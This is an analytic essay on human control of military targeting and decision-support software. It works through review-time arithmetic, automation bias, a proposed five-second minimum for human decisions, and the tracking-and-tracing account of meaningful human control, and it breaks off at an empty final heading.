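# Human control and interface design when military decisions must be made quickly

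## Decision cycles, command interfaces and the human role

Command and control is how military commanders and their staffs find out what is happening, decide what to do and direct forces to do it. Much of this work is now done on screens, and armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives two practical reasons. People cannot review all the data needed for a modern picture of the battlefield, and several armed forces, including the Japanese and British, struggle to recruit and keep staff. A third reason is speed, because software can shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. Most armed forces also promise that a person will still judge each use of force and answer for it. This is often called meaningful human control, though definitions of the phrase differ.

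The military case for speed owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In the early 1970s, Boyd described combat as a cycle of four activities: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Soldiers call it the OODA loop, or the decision cycle. Both sides repeat it continually, and the faster side acts on current information while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. The aviation historian Michael Hankins objects that the loop is vague enough for both admirers and critics to see what they want in it. It is certainly too coarse to show who does what before a weapon is launched, which targeting manuals describe in more detail.

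### From detection to strike

Suppose a surveillance drone flying over a village films a truck carrying a rack of tubes. The truck may be a rocket launcher. If it is, the crew will probably fire and drive off within about twenty minutes.

Air forces plan many of their strikes days ahead. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the order that sends out one day's missions usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. The truck is not in such an order, so striking it calls for "dynamic targeting", which the staff may have to complete in minutes. The six steps, informally called the kill chain, are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

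Finding the truck requires a person to notice it or software to flag it. An analyst looks at the video and decides whether to put the truck forward for a closer look. Fixing it means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. That may take a second drone, in which case an officer has to choose which other task loses one. Identification establishes whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, then, when anyone can tell, what its crew intends. The staff also estimate how long the truck will remain exposed, which sets the engagement window, the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which acting on it can still succeed. Meanwhile an operator tracks the truck on a screen, and if the track breaks, the staff go back to fixing it, or even to finding it again.

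Much of the judgement takes place in the step confusingly called "target". The staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and check the law of war, the rules of engagement (the commander's own limits on when forces may fire) and the list of places that nobody may strike. They then ask for approval from an officer with the authority to give it, who reads their work and approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. The Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest. In the "engage" step, someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Analysts then assess the result from new images.

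People read screens at every one of these steps, but some of their choices matter more than others. If an operator points a camera the wrong way, little is lost except time. The armed forces promise that a person will judge whether the truck is a launcher, who else would die, and whether the strike may go ahead. Review time is the part of the engagement window left for a person to examine a recommendation on such questions before it takes effect. Sensors, staff work and the weapon's flight also take time from the same twenty minutes.

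Air Force doctrine describes several ways to speed up the decision cycle, which affect review time differently. Staff can work on several steps at once. Commanders can settle priorities and rules before any target appears, which the Air Force expects to speed up the reaction greatly. They can also delegate the authority to attack to whichever post has the best view of the situation. If the aircraft that detects the target is armed, its crew may be able to strike without a long round of coordination and approval. Parallel work and early guidance need not reduce the approving officer's review time, whereas using the armed aircraft saves time partly by shortening the approval. The Air Force warns that a compressed cycle leaves less time to coordinate, may result in the use of less suitable weapons, and increases the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Because doctrine describes how a staff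 should work, it does not show how long officers actually spend reviewing a strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role borrow Boyd's image of a loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot use force until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, though Bode adds that this person may have only limited time to veto. When a human is out of the loop (some writers say "off"), the system finds, selects and attacks targets with no person involved, which is also called full autonomy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the image is appealing as a simple way to relate human activity to automated processes.

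The arrangements differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. Suppose software marks the truck as a launcher and the officer never answers. With a human in the loop, the truck drives off because a strike needs the officer's approval. Interface designers call this rule management by consent. With a human on the loop, the missile launches when the countdown ends unless the officer vetoes it, a rule they call management by exception. With a human out of the loop, nobody asks the officer about the target. For example, someone may have launched a munition that circles over the district and attacks whatever matches its description of a rocket launcher.

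Writers define "autonomous weapon" differently. The US Department of Defense applies the term to a system that, after activation, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes systems that an operator supervises. Bode reserves the term for systems with the human off the loop. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch took a middle position in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, counting a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. Because its terms differed from the Pentagon's, Human Rights Watch matched the two sets of labels about five months later in a publication with Harvard Law School's International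 Human Rights Clinic (Human Rights Watch and IHRC 2013). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people still routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

The broad American definition is the most convenient one for comparing interfaces because it depends on what the machine can do once it is activated, regardless of how well anyone supervises it. Under this definition, a system with a human on the loop is a supervised autonomous weapon, and researchers can investigate the quality of the supervision separately.

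A decision-support system falls outside that definition because it gathers data and recommends targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to people. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) explains that a system can have autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole. Puscas's example is software that detects a target, identifies its type and presents it to an operator, who decides whether to attack. Bode divides the uses of decision support into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. For the truck, these could be a map of every vehicle the sensors have detected, a forecast of the road it will take, or advice to strike it with a particular battery. Advice may also come as a course of action, which is a plan stating which forces do what, where and when.

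The difference between management by consent and management by exception is large on paper but shrinks when decisions must be made quickly. An officer who approves a recommendation after a glance and an officer who lets a countdown expire have both allowed an attack they did not examine. Bode worries that in both kinds of system, a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Management by consent still protects against inattention, because the attack stops if the officer is distracted or the radio link fails, whereas under management by exception it goes ahead. This safeguard doesn't help an officer who is paying attention but has forty seconds to decide and knows only what the software has put on the screen.

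### What the person at the screen can know

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* that an operator on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control. An operator who approves each strike needs much the same.

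Puscas uses the standard definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An officer reaches the first level by seeing the truck and a bus forty metres away, the second by realising that the truck is reloading and the bus is collecting schoolchildren, and the third by estimating that the bus will leave in three minutes and the truck in six. The third level changes the decision, because a strike in four minutes would spare the children. An interface that shows the truck's position and type perfectly but omits the bus does not support this reasoning.

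Automation can reduce operators' awareness. Puscas reports what researchers call the automation conundrum, the finding that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they must. People cannot sustain constant attention when they have nothing to do. One expert Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for long stretches until something suddenly does, and the operator has to make sense of it from scratch, however good the display.

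Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, is a separate problem that can affect even an alert operator. For example, an officer might approve a truck as a target because the software labels it a rocket launcher, even though the video shows a well-drilling rig with its pipes stacked on the back. Bode notes that high pressure and stress, the normal conditions of war, strengthen this tendency, and experimenters have tried to measure by how much. Operators can also make the opposite error and dismiss correct warnings because they distrust a good system. The aim, as Puscas puts it, is therefore trust that corresponds to what the system can do.

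### Automating information and automating decisions

The term "in the loop" doesn't specify how much of the work the software has done before a person gets involved. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale in 1978, with ten levels of automation. At level one, the person does everything. At level four, the computer suggests one option. At level five, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level ten, it acts and ignores the person. Levels five and six correspond to what were later called management by consent and management by exception.

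Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens improved on the single ladder in 2000. They divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and each of these four functions can have its own level of automation. In one design for the truck case, software steers the cameras, joins up the sightings, puts the truck, the bus and the school on a single map, and leaves the officer to decide what to do. In another, the officer sees a line of text recommending a strike, with a button beside it. Both designs have a human in the loop, but the first mostly automates the handling of information, while the second also automates the selection of a decision and gives the officer little basis for judging it.

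The boundary between arranging information and making decisions isn't firm, though. Software that ranks forty vehicles and displays only the top five determines that nobody will look at the other thirty-five, even though this counts as arranging information. Bode points out that talking about humans in the loop draws attention to the final approval and away from earlier stages, such as data preparation. The outputs of decision-support systems also tend to lack the context that people need to understand how other people behave. The four functions therefore help show where human judgement might be lost, but they don't guarantee that anything labelled "information" is harmless.

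### What counts as an interface

The international standard that Puscas cites defines a user interface as all the components of an interactive system that "provide information and controls" for a task. These include displays and alerts, as well as default settings, such as how confident the software must be before it shows a vehicle on the map and what happens when nobody answers. They also include the approval steps, which may require one click, two people, or a typed reason, and the means to stop an attack, which are of little use if the link to the missile fails after launch.

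According to Puscas, operators must be able to see the system's status, understand how it will behave, and influence it. Transparency, meaning how far an interface shows what the system is doing, why, and how certain its outputs are, mainly helps with the first two. Human control also depends on training and on limits that commanders set beforehand on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Puscas warns against equating a clear interface with a simple one. Many specialists think that a tidy display hides the complexity of a situation from the user without reducing it.

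Some interface changes do seem to save operators effort on secondary tasks. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where the lens pointed and had little wish to manage the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers therefore worked on interfaces that removed direct steering, so that operators could give more attention to what the camera showed. However, the operators' preference does not show that they identified anything more accurately.

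The drone camera is still a fair model of what armed forces would like from their software, which is to save time on finding and arranging information without reducing the time for judging it. Whether that is possible depends partly on design, because arranging the information may already involve judging it. It also depends on how commanders use the time saved. If better software finds and fixes the truck five minutes sooner, a commander can give those minutes to the officer who has to approve the strike, fire five minutes earlier, or give the same officer a second truck to decide on.

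## Calculating how much time a person has to decide

The officer's review time for the truck in the village is hard to estimate because nobody knows when the crew will drive off. It is easier to estimate for a missile flying towards a ship, because the missile's speed and the curvature of the Earth largely determine the engagement window, and simple arithmetic then gives the review time.

### A missile approaching a ship

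The calculation is:

*Review time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ threat speed − system delay − interceptor flight time*

The minimum intercept range is the closest distance at which the crew can safely hit the missile. Dividing the distance between detection and that point by the missile's speed gives the total time available. The system delay is the time the radar takes to confirm a track, the computers take to classify and display it, and the launcher takes to respond once someone approves. The interceptor then needs time to reach the missile.

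A hypothetical ship has a radar antenna 20 metres above the water, and a missile is approaching it at a height of 5 metres. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the horizon hides the missile until it is quite close. A common approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, which here gives 27.6 km. In this example, the crew must hit the missile at least 2 km away, the equipment takes 10 seconds, and the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, so it needs about 2 seconds to travel 2 km.

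A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, takes 85 seconds to cover the 25.6 km between the horizon and the intercept point. Subtracting the fixed delays of 10 seconds and 2 seconds leaves the officer about 73 seconds for review. A missile at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in 28 seconds and leaves about 16. Tripling the speed cuts the review time by more than three quarters because the fixed delays stay the same.

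Changing one term at a time shows where extra seconds could come from:

| Change to the example | Review time, 300 m/s missile | Review time, 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 s | 16 s |
| Antenna at 40 m instead of 20 m | 99 s | 25 s |
| System delay of 5 s instead of 10 s | 78 s | 21 s |
| Interceptor twice as fast | 74 s | 17 s |
| First intercept at 8 km, leaving room for a second shot | 46 s | 3 s |

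A more sensitive radar on the same mast would not give the officer more time, because the horizon limits how far it can see. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km, which would give the officer roughly four minutes against the faster missile and nearly thirteen against the slower one. Better software and displays can shorten the system delay. Halving it adds five seconds in both cases, which hardly matters when the officer has 73 seconds but is a gain of almost a third when the officer has 16. A clearer display may also help the officer use the available time better, but the formula does not include this effect.

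The last row of the table reflects a captain's choice to leave time for a second shot in case the first interceptor misses. Against the fast missile, that precaution uses up nearly all the review time. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and the officer considers each in turn, the officer has about 18 seconds for each instead of 73. All these figures are upper limits, because the count starts when the track appears on the screen and the officer may be looking at something else.

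### A thousand proposals a day

Most targets are not approaching the person who decides about them. In a headquarters that works through lists of proposed targets, the number of reviewers limits the time available to review each one.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, which takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. This provides 28,800 minutes of review time a day, so each target gets about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time. If two people must examine each target and agree, each person has about 14 minutes. But proposals rarely arrive evenly. If 300 arrive during two busy hours and one person reviews each target, that person has 8 minutes.

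Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 20 wrong targets a day, and reviewers who catch 30% approve 70. Requiring two approvals would reduce these numbers to 4 and 49 if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated and their catch rates stayed the same. But two people looking at the same screen, with the same label on the same truck, will tend to make the same mistakes, and each has half the time. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so catch rates need to be considered alongside the number of correct proposals rejected.

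Faster software increases the number of wrong targets approved even if the reviewers stay just as accurate. If proposals double to 2,000 a day with the same share of errors, reviewers who still catch 80% of the errors despite having half the time would approve 40 wrong targets a day instead of 20, and a commander who looks only at percentages would not see the increase.

These calculations don't show what share of mistaken targets a reviewer would catch in a given number of minutes. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that for lists generated by AI, the share may be low regardless of the time allowed, because the reviewer cannot go through all the intelligence that the software processed. The reviewer can do a sanity check, which the article considers useful for picking up obviously odd targets, but this does not verify the reasoning behind a target that looks normal. Redoing the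 analysis would verify it, but would also cancel much of the benefit of using the software. The argument is persuasive when the reviewer gets only a name and a score. It is weaker when the interface lets the reviewer open the two or three pieces of evidence on which the proposal depends, because 29 minutes is a fair amount of time for looking at a video and a map.

### One operator and several drones

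A similar calculation applies to people who supervise several vehicles at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it performing well again:

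*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is six. While the operator spends a minute on one drone, the other five fly alone, and the operator gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

In this example, however, the operator never rests and never finds two drones in trouble at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping to 70% would reduce the six drones to four, and the target reviewers' 29 minutes to about 20. The paper also adds waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, because a drone waits when the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed a problem. If the average wait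 in the example is one minute, the fan-out falls from six to three and a half.

The idea was tested in a simulation in which one person supervised four highly automated drones attacking air defences. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators who had lost track of the situation. Under management by exception, the drones don't have to wait for approval, but the predicted capacity was still 36% lower than without waiting times because removing the approval step doesn't help an operator who has failed to notice a problem.

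Later work disagrees about whether the simple formula gives an upper limit on team size. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions overestimate how many robots people manage. Their model separates how long a robot can actually work alone from how long its operator believes it can. The more these differ, the further the operator falls short of the possible fan-out. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate, and that the team's size depends partly on the order in which robots get attention. That result comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows the potential of good scheduling more than the actual performance of tired operators. The formula is probably best used as a first estimate and corrected by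 observing real crews.

A bigger difficulty for military use is that the formula doesn't measure how well the operator interprets the video. It counts a drone as supervised if its performance stays above a threshold chosen by the designer, so a drone that holds its route perfectly while its operator mistakes a drilling rig for a rocket launcher could count as a success. Interaction time has a related problem. Olsen and Goodrich point out that most of the effort of interacting with a robot is thinking, which nobody can observe directly. If a new interface cuts interaction time from 60 seconds to 20, the fan-out rises from 6 drones to 16, however the operator had been using the other 40 seconds. That is a real gain if the operator had spent them typing coordinates, but if they had gone on looking at the video, the operator now has less time to judge what it shows.

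### Shortages of time that commanders create

The officer on the ship and the reviewer at headquarters may both feel that they have no time, but for different reasons. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent scarcity of time, which comes from the situation, from induced scarcity, which comes from superiors pressing people to keep up with the software. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the person took another ten minutes. The missile would hit the ship, whereas at headquarters the list awaiting review would usually get longer.

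Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their case of inherently scarce time. A missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, and before then a government has to detect the launch, confirm it, and decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process sensor data faster, leaving leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues think it may not save time, because someone must check a warning with such serious consequences. If software saved two minutes but experts then spent four more checking the warning, leaders would have two minutes less.

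They give several reasons why checking could be slow. A system's accuracy in tests is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular alarm is real. Since real attacks are extremely rare, even a very accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. Machine learning software also makes some errors that a person looking at the same data would not, and an adversary may be able to provoke them. The experts may also want to know why the system raised the alarm, but the workings of a neural network are hard to explain even without a deadline of minutes.

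This argument rests on principle, not on measured times. Officers already check the warnings of existing systems, so the useful comparison is how long checking takes with and without AI. AI would still save time if, for instance, it directed the experts to the raw infrared image that triggered the alarm, but it would lose time if it gave them only a probability. Either way, how much faster the software detects launches is the wrong measure, because leaders need to know how long it takes to get a warning they can believe.

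Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with press reports about Israeli target selection in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. At that pace, a single reviewer could get through 1,000 proposals in under six hours. If the account is right, the short review time had little to do with physical limits. The military could have allowed longer reviews by carrying out fewer strikes or assigning more reviewers.

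The distinction is not always clear. The truck's crew decide how long they stay, but a commander decides whether the officer has one truck to consider or three. Even the ship's 16 seconds depend partly on earlier decisions about whether to send an aircraft with a radar and how close to the enemy's coast to sail. Commanders can also have a serious reason to hurry some decisions. The Cipher Brief article warns that an opponent who lets machines decide will act faster than one who waits for human review, so a pause that protects civilians may also lose battles. But a planned attack on a building still allows more time than missile defence does, and the commander remains responsible for the choice of pace.

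### A five-second minimum

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if Congress was notified, and defensive systems that cannot wait would be exempt. The group's president and two allies (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026) have also urged the congressional armed services committees to add language to the annual defence bill that keeps humans in control of lethal decisions.

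Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the reasoning behind the five-second figure in more detail. It argues that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds and improves more slowly after that, while a delay of around ten seconds begins to have drawbacks of its own. Five seconds lies in the middle. The three- and seven-second figures come from research on drivers who take over from automated cars, and the ten-second figure comes from an experiment on telling friendly soldiers from enemies.

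#### What the drivers did

The report cites a driving study by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated videos of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. Each video lasted 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and indicated which had been going faster or slower than their own.

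How long participants needed depended on the question. They counted the cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20, but they got better at placing the cars up to about 12 seconds, and at judging relative speed between 12 and 20. Judging speed is closer to what a military officer needs to do, because it is the basis for projecting what will happen next. In the village, an officer with seven seconds might register that there is a truck and a bus, but working out that the bus will leave before the truck does takes longer.

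The evidence for the three-second figure is weaker. Participants got no better at placing the cars from side to side after three seconds, but they had only three lanes to choose from. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they would have felt safe taking control. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single lead time suits all situations, because the time needed depends strongly on how complicated the traffic is. They add that their results may underestimate this time, since the participants were not drowsy or distracted and had no driving decisions to make.

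Other takeover studies point to somewhat longer times. Lu, Happee and de Winter summarise earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment that gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu, Coster and de Winter report that these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as people who had been driving all along. They also describe a partial exception, an experiment by Mok and colleagues. Few drivers with 2 seconds' notice got through a dangerous situation safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. This experiment supports five seconds better than the study the proposal relies on.

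#### Whether driving resembles targeting

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls driving a close civilian analogue and says that research on the military task is limited. In both cases, a person who has not been paying full attention must suddenly make sense of a moving scene. But a driver looks at the road, whereas an officer often looks at symbols produced by the same software whose recommendation is in question. Drivers also have years of practice with cars that behave in familiar ways, and they can usually brake if in doubt. They can recognize a car when they see one, whereas the officer's entire problem may be determining whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a drilling rig. Looking at the screen for longer will not help with that if the evidence is somewhere else.

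Some differences suggest that a military operator may need less time than a driver. For example, a trained air-defence operator who has followed a track for several minutes starts with more awareness than a driver looking up from a game. On balance, the driving evidence suggests a minimum time for seeing what is there, but it cannot provide one for judging whether an attack is lawful.

#### A late map and a slow decision

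The ten-second limit comes from Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Participants played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked past one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Players could call up a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. The map was accurate in some rounds and ten seconds out of date in others.

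When the map lagged, participants shot significantly more friendly soldiers but hit enemies about as often as before. Telling them about the lag made no difference. When a friendly soldier appeared where the map showed no blue dot, participants probably took the missing dot as a sign of an enemy.

This experiment measured the effect of old information. It did not give anyone ten seconds to think, or compare quick decisions with slow ones. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times in their first experiment, because they could not tell when a participant had noticed a figure. They also call the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", although earlier military exercises had used it as a target for timely updates. A person can think for ten seconds while the map stays current, so the study sets no upper limit on deliberation.

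When an interface includes a pause for thought, the display has to keep updating during the pause. If the picture freezes when the recommendation appears, an operator who thinks for five seconds will decide based on a picture that is five seconds old. A small label giving the age of the data may not be enough, since a warning did not help Bryant and Smith's participants.

#### The reply and what the rule would change

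Americans for Responsible Innovation anticipates some of these objections. It presents five seconds as a minimum, and says that commanders and services could require much longer where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. It excludes systems that intercept munitions, such as those that protect vehicles from rockets within milliseconds, so the rule would not cover the ship example, even the version with only three seconds to spare. It also says that time is necessary but not enough without training and a good interface. Finally, it argues that the rule would make human involvement the default, so that anyone who wanted to remove the person would have to justify it. This last argument does not depend on the exact number of seconds.

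*Hands on the Trigger* itself says that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, a range that includes the five-second minimum. It cites the mistaken Patriot shootdown of a British aircraft in 2003, where the operator had less than ten seconds. The group concedes that its rule might not have prevented the accident, and an operator with eight seconds would already have had more than the minimum. The group also wants the system to wait for approval when the time runs out, but a five-second countdown under management by exception could satisfy a law that specified only a minimum time. The law would have to require consent as well.

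The exclusions also mean that the rule would apply mainly where time is not inherently short. In an attack on a parked truck or a building, a five-second delay makes almost no difference, so the rule is easy to accept but limited in what it can achieve. It would stop software from firing the instant it made a recommendation, but it would not address the induced scarcity of time described in the reports from Gaza, because a 20-second review easily meets the requirement. At five seconds each, one person could review 1,000 proposals in 83 minutes, so the headquarters with 20 reviewers could comply with the law using only one of them.

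## What meaningful human control is supposed to secure

A headquarters could obey a five-second rule and still approve a thousand targets that nobody had judged. People who call for meaningful human control are trying to define what would be missing in such a case. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) traces the demand to three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that machines may fail to tell civilians from fighters, or to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, so more people would die wrongly. The second, held by some critics, is that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives, however accurate it is. The third is that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

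An arrangement that meets one of these objections may not meet the others. Requiring an officer to sign for every strike lets investigators identify who approved it, but it prevents mistakes only if the officer can recognise them.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence document described a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, and called this "entirely legal" provided the system properly assessed the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objects that "human control" alone excludes very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission.

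Article 36 said that meaningful control requires information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need to know what else is in the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, what the mission is for, and what immediate and later effects the weapon will have. A person must start the attack by a positive action, which appears to rule out management by exception. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. These requirements apply to "individual attacks". One attack may hit several objects, but a person loses meaningful control when the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh consideration. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

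Others adopted the phrase but often dropped the words about individual attacks. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned of the confusion, since people could now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. For example, a commander can have full control over a circling munition at launch but none over which truck it hits an hour later. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) ties the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets.

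Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared what campaigners were asking for with the way armed forces already use weapons. They found three components of meaningful human control. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators are trained to control it. People therefore exercise part of this control long before any attack. The think tank that published the work, the Center for a New American Security, stressed that these points describe how people control present weapons and do not settle whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS 2015).

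In April 2016, Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Moyes, gave delegates at a UN meeting a fuller list of the elements of human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They began from the view that most people reject machines that use force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. They argued that control improves when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; when users have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; when people can act and intervene in time; and when somebody is accountable. These elements apply before, during and after the fighting.

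Some of their details apply directly to interfaces. Engineers should design for the practical user rather than an ideal one in a laboratory. A person should start an attack while the information behind it is still relevant. The ten-second-old map in Bryant and Smith's experiment would not always meet that condition. Their idea of timely intervention is much looser, since it can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene.

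These lists name the elements of meaningful control but don't specify how much of each is needed. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments and others still have to define the concept together, and they regard the choice of a threshold as political. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states agree only on keeping people responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition. They cite one that does mention time, from Boardman and Butcher's 2019 technical paper for NATO. Under that definition, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence the system, whether to get the result they want or to limit harm, but it doesn't specify how early that must be.

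### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their test for whether control exists in a given case from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked when people control their everyday actions well enough to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia might see a stranger in the street who needs help and recognise the reason to go out, but fail the first condition because they still can't do it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

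In military settings, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the officer, the software, the interface and the weapon as a single process. Their first condition for meaningful human control, tracking, is that this process responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, they ask what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose an officer relies on software to detect children near a target. The software tracks this fact if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent.

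Meaningful human control requires more than correct answers, because a system can reach them for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background of photographs. It sorted its pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be at the screen when the attack happens. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they decided to drink before driving.

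Both conditions can fail in one hurried approval. The interface gives the officer forty seconds to decide, although the truck in the village will stay for another six minutes. It shows a map, a red symbol labelled "rocket launcher, 94%", and buttons to approve or reject, and the officer approves.

The tracking condition depends partly on what would have happened if the truck had been a well-drilling rig. If the software recognises launchers by their racks of tubes, it would have shown the same symbol, and the officer would have pressed the same button. The approval therefore fails the condition even if the truck really was a launcher, because nothing in the process would have stopped a strike on a drilling rig. The interface can also prevent the officer's own reasons from affecting the strike. With only two buttons and a forty-second limit, an officer who wants to wait until the school bus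 has left cannot order a delay.

Tracing fails if the necessary understanding is spread across people who each rely on the others. The engineers know they never tested the classifier on drilling rigs, but they assume an officer checks every target. The officer accepts responsibility for the strike but believes the 94% already accounts for drilling rigs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a system's limits and commanders who overestimate it. A court could try the officer, whose name is in the log, but nobody both understood the weakness and felt responsible for its consequences.

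Live video of the truck, a button for postponing the strike, and training on what the classifier can't distinguish would do more to fix these failures than another minute with the same screen. Some of these fixes take only seconds to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

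An army could test tracking in an exercise by mixing mislabelled drilling rigs into the list of targets and counting how many of those strikes officers stop. But the theory sets no pass mark, and people may have to choose a reasonable threshold for each purpose. It also leaves open whose reasons count, since these may belong to a designer, a commander or a legislator. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, both tracking and tracing are satisfied. The theory allows this result because control makes the commander clearly guilty without making the attack right. Tracking and tracing are therefore better at securing responsibility than at protecting the people in the village.

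### Turning the idea into a design

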